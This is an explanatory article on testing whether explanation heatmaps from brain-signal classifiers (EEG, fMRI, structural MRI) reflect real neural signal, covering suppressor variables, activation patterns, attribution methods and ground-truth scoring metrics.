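# Testing whether explanations of brain-signal classifiers recover real neural signal

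## Brain classifiers, heatmaps and why they are hard to check

A brain-signal classifier is a statistical model that assigns a recording or scan of a person's brain to a category, such as left hand or right hand, depressed or healthy, or dementia or normal ageing. Some similar models predict a number instead, such as the person's age. Most recent models are deep neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of simple arithmetic units. Training adjusts the network's weights, often millions of them, until its outputs match the known answers. Nobody can tell what the network relies on by reading those weights. Researchers therefore use an attribution method, which scores every part of an input by how much it mattered to the model's output, and draw the scores over the scalp or brain as a heatmap.

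Explanation methods are now routine in brain imaging. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) reviewed about 409 studies from 2017 to 2025 that applied them to brain scans. Researchers working with scalp recordings have been slower to adopt them. A November 2021 literature search reported in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* (Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal, 2023) found 5,951 papers on neural networks and scalp recordings, and only 33 that explained their models in some form.

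A hospital wants to know that a diagnosis rests on diseased tissue and not on a scanner artifact. A neuroscientist may hope that the network has found something about the disease that people had missed. Both need the heatmap to be right, and checking it requires ground truth, meaning the features known, by construction or by independent evidence, to carry the signal. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024) reviewed 75 imaging studies in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* and noted that ground truth is typically unavailable. This is to be expected, because researchers who already knew which parts of the brain carried the signal would have much less use for a heatmap.

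### Three kinds of recording

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp many times a second. The classifier's input is a grid of numbers, with a row for each electrode and a column for each time sample. Some EEG classifiers drive brain-computer interfaces, which let a paralysed person control a device, and others screen clinical recordings. *EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026) examines current models such as BIOT, LaBraM and EEGMamba. Developers first train these models on tens of thousands of hours of unlabelled EEG and then fit them to a task such as detecting depression. A heatmap can score electrodes, moments in time or frequency bands.

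Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the oxygen level of the blood, which changes when nearby neurons become more active. The scanner divides the brain into small boxes called voxels. According to Stelzer, Lohmann and colleagues (2014), in *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, voxels are typically about 3 mm on a side, and roughly 50,000 cover a brain. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, built typical classifiers. One used a map of brain activity from a single trial to identify which of five body parts the person was moving: left or right fingers, left or right toes, or tongue. Its accuracy averaged 96.2% on people who were not in the training data. Another identified whether a person was viewing bodies, faces, places or tools, with 77.8% accuracy.

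Structural MRI shows the brain's anatomy, not its activity. A classifier trained on these scans relies on differences in the volume, thickness or brightness of tissue, such as the shrinkage that comes with dementia, so "signal" here means an anatomical difference associated with the label. The largest experiments on heatmaps use scans from UK Biobank, a British health study with more than 45,000 usable brain scans at a resolution of 1 mm.

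### One source, many electrodes

Current from an active patch of cortex spreads through brain tissue, skull and scalp before an electrode picks it up. This is volume conduction, and it mixes the sources together. If s lists the activity of every source at one moment and x lists the electrode readings, then

x = Ms

where each entry of the matrix M gives the strength with which one source reaches one electrode. Brunner, Billinger and colleagues (2016), in *Volume Conduction Influences Scalp-Based Connectivity Estimates*, calculated M from a realistic head model for three sources, each directly under an electrode. C3 and C4 are the standard names for electrodes over the left and right of the head, and F4 sits further forward on the right.

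| Electrode | Source under C3 | Source under C4 | Source under F4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 25.62 | 1.51 | −3.77 |
| C4 | 1.25 | 19.70 | 2.68 |
| F4 | 0.64 | 7.84 | 30.95 |

The source under C4 reaches F4 at about 40% of its strength at C4. The source under F4 appears at C3, on the other side of the head, with its sign reversed. Brunner and colleagues point out that this arrangement is favorable, because most real sources do not project straight up to the nearest electrode. *Spatial and temporal resolutions of EEG* puts the spatial resolution of ordinary scalp EEG at around 5 to 9 cm. It adds that the reference electrode causes further blur, because every voltage is a difference from that electrode, which has its own mixture of sources.

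Heatmaps are hard to check because it is unclear which electrode is "the right electrode". A classifier that uses the source under C4 may also draw on F4, and a map that highlights both is then correct about the model. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal had this problem even in simulated data, where they had placed the source themselves. Volume conduction gave every channel a true value above zero, so no electrode was plainly wrong.

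### Voxels that share information

Voxels have definite locations in the brain, but their signals are far from independent. The blood response in fMRI spreads over several millimetres, partly because veins carry oxygen-rich blood away from the active spot, as *The Effect of Spatial Smoothing on Representational Similarity* explains. Many laboratories then blur the images to reduce noise. Stelzer and colleagues calculated that with a blur twice as wide as a voxel, which is ordinary practice, more than 90% of the signal at any point comes from the surrounding voxels.

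A classifier may benefit when neighbouring voxels share a signal. In simulations described in *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, accuracy rose as the researchers spread the signal over more neighbours. But the sharing makes heatmaps harder to interpret. If two voxels, A and B, always hold the same value, then models that compute A, B and 3A − 2B all give identical predictions. Yet an accurate heatmap shows only A for the first model, only B for the second, and both with opposite signs for the third. Real voxels are never perfect copies, but noise in training can settle which of several near-copies a network uses. Thomas and colleagues similarly argue that a network trained on real scans may leave out some redundant voxels, so that its map covers only part of the region that a voxel-by-voxel analysis picks out.

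In structural scans, the correlations run across the whole brain because head size, age and the scanner affect many regions at once. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, give the example of a model that predicts the volume of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. The model can do well by using the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the middle of the brain, because their size is correlated with that of the hippocampus. If the heatmap then highlights the ventricles, we can't tell from the map alone whether the model used them or the attribution method made an error.

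### How attribution methods assign scores

The methods compute different quantities, which alone explains some of the disagreement between them. Here f(x) is the model's output on the input x, such as a predicted age. One entry of the input, such as a voxel, is xᵢ, and rᵢ is its score.

The gradient method, often called saliency, takes the slope of the output with respect to each entry:

rᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

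A high score means that a tiny change in that voxel would move the output a lot. In deep networks the slopes jump about from one voxel to the next, which makes the maps grainy. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input, computes the gradient, and averages over many noisy copies:

rᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ |∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ|

Here εₖ is the noise in copy k. Thomas and colleagues used 50 copies and Siegel and colleagues used 20.

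Guided backpropagation changes the gradient as it passes back through the network. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. At each ReLU, guided backpropagation also sets any negative gradient to zero, so only positive influences reach the map.

Input times gradient multiplies the slope by the value of the input:

rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient and input times gradient can rank the same features differently. Suppose f = 2x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. The gradient gives scores of 2 and 1, so x₁ ranks first. Input times gradient gives 2 and 5, so x₂ ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient describes how the output would respond to a change in each feature, while the product describes how much each feature contributes to the output of 7.

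Slopes have a blind spot where the output has levelled off. Imagine that predicted age rises with the size of the ventricles up to a point and then stays flat. For a patient beyond that point the gradient is zero, even though the ventricles have added years to the prediction. Integrated Gradients deals with this by choosing a baseline input b, moving in a straight line from b to x, and averaging the slopes along the way:

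rᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the output for this person and the output for the baseline. DeepLift divides up the same difference by comparing each network unit's activity for x with its activity for b, then passing shares of the output difference back layer by layer to the input.

Both methods' scores depend on the baseline. In the small case above, Integrated Gradients gives scores of 2 and 5 with a baseline of zero, but 0 and 1 with a baseline of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4. An all-zero image is a common baseline for photographs, but Siegel and colleagues object to using it for brain scans, where a zero voxel represents non-brain tissue or a scan fault rather than a neutral brain. They used an average brain as DeepLift's baseline instead.

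Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and hands it down through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ) Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activity of unit i in the lower layer, wᵢⱼ is the weight from it to unit j in the layer above, and h runs over all the units that feed j. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. LRP is a family of methods, because users can choose other rules for dividing the relevance, such as ones that favour positive contributions. With the plainest rule in every layer, LRP gives the same result as input times gradient.

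GradCAM stops short of the input. It works with the feature maps in a late layer of a convolutional network, which are small, coarse images Aₖ showing where the network has detected pattern k. It averages the gradient of the output over each feature map to get a weight αₖ, and then computes

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

and stretches the result to the size of the scan. The map can be no finer than that late layer. For a small structure in a large three-dimensional image, that's a real handicap.

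### Brain age in multiple sclerosis

Siegel and colleagues compared several of these methods on the clinical research question of whether a brain-age model uses large ventricles in patients with multiple sclerosis (MS) as a sign of age. A brain-age model learns to predict age from the scans of healthy people. When it overestimates the ages of patients with a neurodegenerative disease, researchers often take this as a sign that the disease resembles accelerated ageing. MS damages the brain's white matter, and patients tend to have enlarged ventricles, as older people do.

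The team trained a standard three-dimensional convolutional network on scans from about 26,700 people without neurological or psychiatric diagnoses. They computed heatmaps for 142 patients with MS and healthy controls matched to them on sex, age, education, income, neighbourhood deprivation and genetic background. From each map they kept only the scores that pushed the predicted age up. They blurred the maps slightly, put them on a common scale, and tested at every voxel whether the scores differed between patients and controls, allowing for age and sex.

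LRP, GradCAM and guided backpropagation gave the region around the ventricles higher scores in patients than in controls, which suggests that the model treats enlarged ventricles as a sign of ageing. SmoothGrad, DeepLift and input times gradient gave the same region lower scores in patients, as if the model had learned to discount changes due to disease. Siegel and colleagues suggest that it could have learned this from people in the training set whose illness was still undiagnosed. When they trained a second network from a different random start, with the scans in a different order, the methods disagreed in the same way.

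They conclude that the two accounts cannot both be true. That may be a little hasty, because the methods measure different things. If the effect of ventricle size levels off, a patient's ventricles could add many years to the prediction and still have a gradient near zero, in which case LRP and SmoothGrad would both be right. But DeepLift should detect such a contribution, since it compares the patient with an average brain, and its results agreed with SmoothGrad's. So did the results of input times gradient, even though it is the simplest version of LRP. It seems more likely that at least one group of methods misdescribes the model.

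The usual safeguards did not resolve the disagreement. Both sets of maps passed a strict test of statistical significance, which guards against chance differences between people but not against bias in the attribution method. Training a second network showed only that each method was consistent. A vote among the six methods would have tied three to three, and would have been weak evidence anyway because several of them share most of their arithmetic. Two teams could have published opposite findings about MS if one had run only LRP and the other only SmoothGrad. The same paper later favours SmoothGrad, based on scans where the location of the signal is known.

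### Three reasons a heatmap can look wrong

The question usually stays open, as two results from the autumn of 2026 show. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) compared heatmaps from brain-tumour classifiers with outlines drawn by experts. Maps from GradCAM and related methods placed between 0.25 and 6.2 times as much of their heat inside the tumour as expected by chance. For models built on transformers, a newer type of network, the maps often highlighted the border of the image. *Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* (2026) found a similar pattern in ViT3D, a model that sorts scans into healthy, dementia and Parkinson's disease. ViT3D scored best of the five models tested, but its average GradCAM map had a hotspot at one side edge of the image for nearly every type of scan.

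One possible reason is that the attribution method doesn't accurately show what the model relies on. The tumour classifier may rely on the tumour, while GradCAM's coarse grid spreads the score over the surrounding area.

Alternatively, the method may be accurate and the model may rely on a confound, meaning something other than the neural signal of interest that differs between the classes and lets a model tell them apart. A hotspot at the edge of the image would fit this if, for example, one clinic sent mostly dementia patients and also framed its scans differently. Ma and Wang give the example of an EEG model that classifies accurately by detecting uneven electrical contact at the electrodes. Confounds can carry a lot of information. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (Rahman, Shuva and colleagues, 2026) predicted the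 cognitive test scores of American children. Facts such as age, sex, family income, head size and the scanner's serial number explained about 25% of the variation in total score by themselves, and adding the best combination of scans raised this to about 37%. A network that can detect head size or the make of the scanner from an image already has some predictive information before it uses any particular brain region.

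The remaining possibility, which also applies to the MS example, is that the map is right, the model uses real signal, and the expectation about the brain is mistaken. A tumour can displace or swell tissue outside the expert's outline, and that tissue may be informative. Expectations about brain function often come from analyses that test one voxel at a time, whereas a network can use voxels that are informative only in combination. It can also use a suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the target by itself but helps cancel noise in another feature.

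It is not always clear whether the problem is a bad attribution method, a confound or a mistaken expectation. A model that estimates the hippocampus from the ventricles is using real anatomy, and whether to call that a confound or a mistaken expectation depends on what the researcher wanted to learn. The distinction still matters in practice, because a bad attribution method needs to be replaced with a better one, a confound requires new data or a new model, and finding that an expectation was mistaken may be a discovery.

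Each available test separates only some of these causes. Scrambling the model's weights and checking that the heatmap changes can expose a bad attribution method, but a model that relies on a confound will still pass. Planting a signal at a known location removes most of the doubt about confounds and expectations, so an error points to the attribution method, but only for the kind of signal planted. If deleting the highlighted features ruins the model's accuracy, the model probably depended on them, but they could have come from the brain or from a loose electrode. When a heatmap disagrees with published maps of brain function, any of the three causes could be responsible.

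## Two meanings of a correct explanation

A heatmap can be correct about the model, by showing which inputs the model used, or correct about the brain, by showing where the neural signal is. Most attribution methods compute something about the model, but readers of a brain-imaging paper usually care about the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that these two kinds of correctness can differ even for a linear model that makes no errors. Perfect prediction therefore does not guarantee that a correct explanation of the model shows where the neural signal is.

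### A perfect model that uses an empty channel

Their simplest example has two channels. Channel 1 records the brain signal s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Suppose that s has variance 1, d has variance 4, and the two are unrelated. Channel 1 alone predicts the signal poorly, because four fifths of its variance comes from the heartbeat, and channel 2 alone doesn't predict it at all. But x₁ − x₂ = s, so a linear model with weights of 1 and −1 recovers the signal exactly. For example, when s is 1 and d is 3, the channels read 4 and 3, and the model outputs 1.

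The two weights are equally large. Anyone who drew them on a scalp map would conclude that both electrodes pick up the signal, although channel 2 contains none of it. Channel 2 is a suppressor variable. Its weight isn't a training error, because a model without channel 2 could explain only 20% of the variance in s.

A classifier can even give the larger weight to a channel that carries no class signal. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two classes differ on average only in channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best possible classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone. Similarly, a classifier that detects the brain's response to a picture may subtract the activity from just before the picture appeared. A heatmap over time would then highlight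 that period, even though the brain had nothing to respond to yet.

### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to work out how each channel changes when the decoded signal changes. Let w be the list of weights and ŝ = wᵀx the model's output, with every variable measured from its average. Now describe the channels as multiples of that output plus leftover noise:

x = aŝ + ε

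The list a is the activation pattern. If the leftover noise is uncorrelated with the output, then multiplying both sides by ŝ and averaging gives Cov(x, ŝ) = a Var(ŝ). Since ŝ is a weighted sum of the channels, Cov(x, ŝ) is also equal to Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. Therefore

a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

In the two-channel example, Σ has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). The first row gives 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1 and the second gives 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0. Dividing these by the output's variance, which is 1, gives the activation pattern (1, 0). When the output rises by 1, on average channel 1 rises by 1 and channel 2 does not change.

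Haufe and colleagues tried this on simulated data with 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. They put the signal in the upper left and lower left corners and a much stronger disturbance in the upper left and upper right. Over 100 datasets, the activation patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true layout of the signal, while the raw weights of three classifiers reached only 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76. All three had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal, consistently enough to pass a significance test. Even the classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, which researchers often use to get cleaner maps, had these misplaced weights.

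A similar contrast appeared in a real EEG recording of a person resting with closed eyes. Because of volume conduction, a single source in the brain should produce a smooth map on the scalp. For five components of the alpha rhythm (8–13 Hz), the best-fitting single source reproduced the activation patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the weights with correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56.

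Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that these examples depend on weak signals. They took resting recordings from 38 electrodes inside the skull of an epilepsy patient, invented two experimental conditions, and added an artificial response to the trials of one condition. They varied the response's strength and the number of electrodes that carried it. Two types of linear classifier ranked electrodes without the response highly mainly when the response was weak, and even then seldom placed them in the top ten.

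This is somewhat reassuring for strong, widespread signals. But the range of signal strengths that Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda report for real recordings includes the weak cases, and they concede that it is hard to know which case applies to a particular study. They also used the patient's natural resting brain activity as noise, without a dominant disturbance like the one in Haufe and colleagues' simulation.

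### What the correction assumes

The activation pattern is only as reliable as the output used to calculate it. Suppose poor training left the two-channel model with weights of 1 and −0.5. Its output would be s + 0.5d, and the same calculation would give a pattern of (1.5, 1). Channel 2 would reappear in the pattern because the output still contains some heartbeat. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking the decoder's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

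Kia (2016), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Brain Decoding*, notes that covariance matrices are hard to estimate from the small samples common in neuroimaging. This may be less of a problem for a model with one output, because Σw is then the covariance of each channel with that output, and the researcher needs only one number per channel instead of one for every pair of channels. Each of those numbers is still noisy when there are few scans.

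The correction doesn't remove confounds either. If the heartbeat differs between the two conditions, channel 2 carries information about the condition, and its entry in the pattern is no longer zero. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge this, pointing out that two brain processes may be correlated because the brain works that way or because the experiment was badly designed, and that data analysis can't show which.

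For ordinary least-squares models, the activation pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the target. An analysis that tests one channel at a time, as in a GLM map, already provides that information. The classifier predicts better, but its activation pattern adds no further information. For other linear models, the pattern is only approximately proportional to the covariance.

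Deep networks are harder because they have no single list of weights. The gradient changes from one input to the next, so substituting it for w would give a different answer for each person, and the derivation above would not apply to any of them. Haufe and colleagues expect an exact formula only in very special cases. A researcher can still fit x = aŝ + ε to a network's outputs by regression, but this produces one map for the whole dataset and detects only linear relationships. PatternNet and PatternAttribution estimate a pattern for each unit of the network and pass the results back to the input. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) is a more recent attempt at the same problem.

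### Requiring a statistical association

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, turned the lesson of the two-channel example into a requirement for attribution methods in general. With y as the target, they propose that

xᵢ is important ⇒ xᵢ and y are statistically dependent

Any kind of dependence on the target counts, but the feature must have it on its own, not only in combination with other features. A good heatmap must show only features that are associated with the target, but it need not show all of them, because a model may ignore some. An advantage of this definition is that it refers only to the data, so an experimenter who generates the data knows the ground truth before training any model.

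In their medical example, a blood marker reveals a disease, its normal level differs between men and women, and the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A doctor who sees that sex was "important" may wrongly conclude either that one sex is more prone to the disease or that the model is unreliable because sex is known to be irrelevant.

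*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that this undermines two of the main uses of heatmaps. Experts cannot reject a model just because its map highlights a feature unrelated to the disease, since that feature may be a suppressor. They also cannot use the map to find confounds, because confounds are associated with the target and the map doesn't separate associated features from suppressors.

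### The linear benchmark

To see how existing methods perform, Wilming and colleagues generated images of 8 × 8 pixels with the same corner layout as Haufe and colleagues' simulation. Each image was a weighted sum of three parts:

x = λ₁ay + λ₂dρ + λ₃η

Here y is the class, −1 or 1, and a is the layout of the signal. The disturbance has layout d and a random strength ρ, and η is noise that is correlated across pixels. The ground truth is the set of pixels where a is not zero. The team made 100 datasets of 1,000 images for each of five signal strengths, from λ₁ = 0 to 0.08, and trained linear classifiers on them. At the highest strength the classifiers were almost perfect, so the errors in the maps do not come from inaccurate classifiers.

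They scored each map by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen empty one. Guessing gives 0.5. They also measured the share of pixels above a strict threshold that contained signal, because this measure doesn't lower a map's score for omitting signal the model didn't use.

The activation pattern, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and FIRM came close to a perfect score. FIRM measures how much the model's expected output varies with the value of one feature. LRP scored in the middle, as did SHAP, a widely used method described below. LIME and permutation importance levelled off near 0.6. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, and permutation importance measures how much accuracy falls when a feature's values are shuffled across images. In the example maps, permutation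 importance and LRP gave more weight to the upper right corner, which had only disturbance, than to the lower left, which had only signal.

The winning methods had an advantage, however, because in this linear setting the activation pattern directly estimates a, which defines the right answer. Wilming and colleagues also noticed that the maps from PatternNet and PatternAttribution for a single image looked almost the same as the average map and hardly resembled the image itself. That is harmless when the signal is always in the same place, but it would be a serious fault in a clinic, where the doctor wants to know about one patient's scan. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that the popular methods have a weakness than that the winners solve it, and Wilming and colleagues don't claim that suppressors cause as much trouble in real data. Later benchmarks extend the design to non-linear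 problems.

### Which methods give a suppressor a score

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) replaced the simulations with algebra. They took two features with correlated noise, only one of which carries the class, and worked out what each method does with the best possible linear classifier. If the noise has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation c, the classifier's weights are in the ratio

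w₁ : w₂ = 1 : −cσ₁/σ₂

The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise in the two features is uncorrelated.

SHAP is based on Shapley values, which come from game theory. It reveals the features one at a time, measures how much the expected output changes at each step, and averages each feature's change over all possible orders. Users must decide what to assume about the features not yet revealed. One version draws their values independently of the known features, and another accounts for correlations between the two.

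The scores below are for the two-channel example at the moment when the channels read 4 and 3. They follow from the definitions if the signal and disturbance are normally distributed with an average of zero.

| Method | Channel 1 | Channel 2 (no signal) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, keeping the sign | 1 | −1 |
| Input times gradient | 4 | −3 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 4 | −3 |
| SHAP, ignoring correlations | 4 | −3 |
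| SHAP, allowing for correlations | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Rise in squared error when the channel is set to zero | 5 | 4 |
| Rise in squared error when the channel is shuffled | 10 | 8 |
| FIRM | 0.45 | 0 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

Only FIRM and the activation pattern give channel 2 a score of zero. Both account for how the channels vary together in the data. The second version of SHAP does too, but it gives channel 2 a nonzero score, so using the correlations is not sufficient. When channel 1 reads 4, the best guess for the signal is 0.8. Learning that channel 2 reads 3 moves the guess to 1, and this version of SHAP gives channel 2 half the credit for that improvement.

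The rows on deleting and shuffling show that removing the empty channel does almost as much damage as removing the one with the signal. A test that deletes the features a heatmap highlights would therefore count against the activation pattern, even though that map correctly shows where the signal is.

### The case for showing the suppressor

A map that leaves out channel 2 is hard to defend as a description of the model, because the model uses that channel. If the electrode for channel 2 comes loose and reads zero, the output becomes s + d, and its correlation with the signal drops from 1 to 0.45. An engineer who maintains a brain-computer interface needs to know about that dependence, but the activation pattern of (1, 0) doesn't show it.

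Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, similarly argue that neither of the two versions of SHAP is better in general and that the choice depends on the application. In their two test cases, credit scoring and biological discovery, different versions did better. A person refused a loan wants to know which changes would alter the decision, so the explanation should stick to what the model does. A biologist uses the model to learn about the underlying biology. But calling the version that allows for correlations "true to the data" is too strong here. As *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains, that version can also credit a feature because it is correlated with one the model depends on. By the calculation above, it also still gives the suppressor a score.

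Haufe and colleagues had made a similar distinction between applications. A surgeon deciding where to cut must know where a brain function is located, whereas someone building an interface for a paralysed patient mostly needs accurate decoding. Wilming and colleagues also accept that a map of what influences the model can help with debugging. They object to reading such a map without knowing how the features vary together, because the method treats channels 1 and 2 as if they could change independently, which never happens in the data. They suggest keeping only the features that appear both in a conventional heatmap and in a statistical test of association. In the two-channel example, this correctly leaves channel 1.

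Kia offers another standard, in which the reference map is the weights of an ideal linear decoder. A map scores well if it points in the same direction as those weights, on average over different samples of the data. In the two-channel example, (1, −1) gets a perfect score of 1 and the activation pattern gets 0.71. This standard suits someone who wants to know whether training found the best decoder, but it does not help the surgeon.

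The association requirement can exclude real signal. For example, two brain regions might each be active on a random half of the trials in each condition. In condition A they are always active together, and in condition B exactly one of them is active at a time. Neither region's activity distinguishes the conditions by itself, but the two together distinguish them perfectly. Both regions would count as unimportant under the requirement, and their activation pattern would also be zero. Such a case is plausible, since many neuroscientists study how regions work together. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that in non-linear problems the information may lie entirely in the dependencies between features, and they leave a suitable definition to future work.

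In structural scans, the requirement may instead exclude too little. Because correlations run across the whole brain, nearly every voxel could show some association with the target, given tens of thousands of scans. Wilming and colleagues say it is unclear what the correct score would be for a suppressor that contains a trace of the signal.

The association requirement seems most useful for checking claims about the brain when each region is informative by itself. It is a poor basis for saying that a heatmap misrepresents a model.

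### What each kind of map says about causes

*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) shows that researchers can learn more by keeping both kinds of map. An encoding model, such as a GLM, predicts brain activity from the experimental condition. A feature is relevant for encoding if it varies with the condition when considered alone, which is the same test as the association requirement. A decoding model, such as a classifier, predicts the condition from brain activity. A feature is relevant for decoding if it adds information about the condition when all the other features are known.

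The causal meaning also depends on whether the recorded activity comes after a stimulus or before a response, such as a movement. Weichwald and colleagues give the following rules for combining the two models.

| Relevant for encoding | Relevant for decoding | If a stimulus came first | If a response came afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Effect of the stimulus | Possible cause of the response |
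| Yes | No | Indirect effect only | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither | Neither |

Suppressors are in the third row. The stimulus and the disturbance both affect channel 1, which makes channel 1 a collider in causal terms. Once we know the value of channel 1, learning about the disturbance also tells us something about the stimulus. *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses the same idea to define suppressors.

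Weichwald and colleagues prefer to say that such features provide "brain state context", rather than calling them confounds as other researchers had, because they can be informative about the brain. They cite an earlier study in which fast gamma oscillations did not vary with the condition but did help with decoding. Assuming that all the relevant causes had been measured, the study concluded that gamma activity influences a slower rhythm over the sensorimotor cortex. Discarding every feature that did not vary with the condition would have prevented this finding.

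Under these rules, relevance for decoding does not support causal conclusions in either type of experiment without an encoding model, so a heatmap alone is not enough. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap can highlight a region that has no signal and only provides context. It can also omit a region that the stimulus affects, for instance if that region just passes on another region's response and so adds no new information.

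Weichwald and colleagues tried the combination on EEG from 17 men as they followed instructions either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They separated the recordings into six sources and measured the power of each between 8 and 14 Hz. All six varied with the instruction, but only the sources in the sensorimotor and visual cortex were relevant for decoding. They concluded that the other four, including one in the anterior cingulate, responded only indirectly. This conclusion makes anatomical sense, but it treats a failure to find relevance as evidence that there is none. The decoders were right on only 53% to 84% of trials, depending on the person, where guessing gives 50%. The sixth source had a p-value of 0.126, not far above the cutoff of 0.10 for calling it irrelevant. The rules also assume that causal influences never cancel each other exactly, which nobody can test.

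The most favourable row of rules does not apply to many clinical classifiers. An encoding map can show effects because the experimenter can present stimuli in random order, but nobody can assign multiple sclerosis at random. A brain region associated with the diagnosis could reflect the disease, a cause of the disease, or another difference between patients and controls, such as age or medication. Converting a classifier's weights into an activation pattern does not show which.

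## Scoring a heatmap against a known region

A researcher who knows which voxels carry the signal still needs a score for how well a heatmap matches them, especially when comparing a dozen attribution methods on thousands of scans. Researchers use several such scores, and these can rank the same two maps in opposite orders.

### Two maps of ten voxels

In a hypothetical brain of ten voxels, only the first two carry the signal. Map A gives these two voxels scores of 5 and 0, five of the other voxels a 1, and the remaining three a 0. Map B gives both signal voxels a 2 and every other voxel a 1.

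Relevance mass accuracy (RMA) is the share of a map's total score that falls inside the ground-truth region:

RMA = (sum of scores inside the region) / (sum of all scores)

Map A has 5 of its 10 points inside the region, so its RMA is 0.50. Map B has 4 of 12, or 0.33.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which Wilming and colleagues used in their linear benchmark, depends only on how often signal voxels outscore empty ones, with a tie counting as half. Two signal voxels and eight empty ones make 16 pairs. In map B, the signal voxel scores higher in all 16, so the AUROC is 1.00. In map A, the signal voxel with a score of 5 scores higher in all eight of its pairs, while the one with a score of 0 ties in three and loses in five. The AUROC is therefore 9.5 out of 16, or 0.59.

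So map A is better by RMA and map B is better by AUROC. Both results are reasonable. Map A has a bright spot on one signal voxel but misses the other completely. Map B gives every signal voxel more heat than any empty voxel, but the differences are so small that two thirds of its heat is on empty voxels.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) introduced RMA for a network that answers questions about pictures of coloured shapes. If the question is what a small cyan sphere is made of, the heat should fall on that sphere. Arras and colleagues wanted a score that doesn't drop when a map covers only part of the object, because the network may need only part of it to answer. The same argument applies to brain scans, where a network can leave out redundant voxels. But a map with all its heat on a single voxel of the hippocampus would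 also get a perfect RMA.

### Other ways to score the match

The table adds three more scores for the same two maps, along with a uniform map that gives every voxel the same value.

| Score | Map A | Map B | Uniform map | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMA | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Heat outside the region |
| AUROC | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Signal voxels ranked below empty ones |
| Dice overlap, top two voxels | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Missed voxels and extra voxels |
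| Cosine similarity | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.45 | Wrong proportions between voxels |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0 | Scores that don't distinguish signal from empty voxels |

Dice overlap compares two sets of voxels. If M is the set that the map highlights and G is the true region, then

Dice = 2|M ∩ G| / (|M| + |G|)

The researcher must first decide how high a voxel must score to count as highlighted. In the table, the two highest-scoring voxels count, with ties broken at random for the uniform map. Arras and colleagues object to intersection over union, a measure closely related to Dice, because it favours maps that cover the whole object.

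Cosine similarity treats the map m and the reference g as two lists of numbers and measures whether they have the same proportions:

cosine = Σ mᵢgᵢ / (√Σmᵢ² × √Σgᵢ²)

It equals 1 when the map is an exact multiple of the reference. Unlike RMA, it can use a reference in which some places carry more signal than others.

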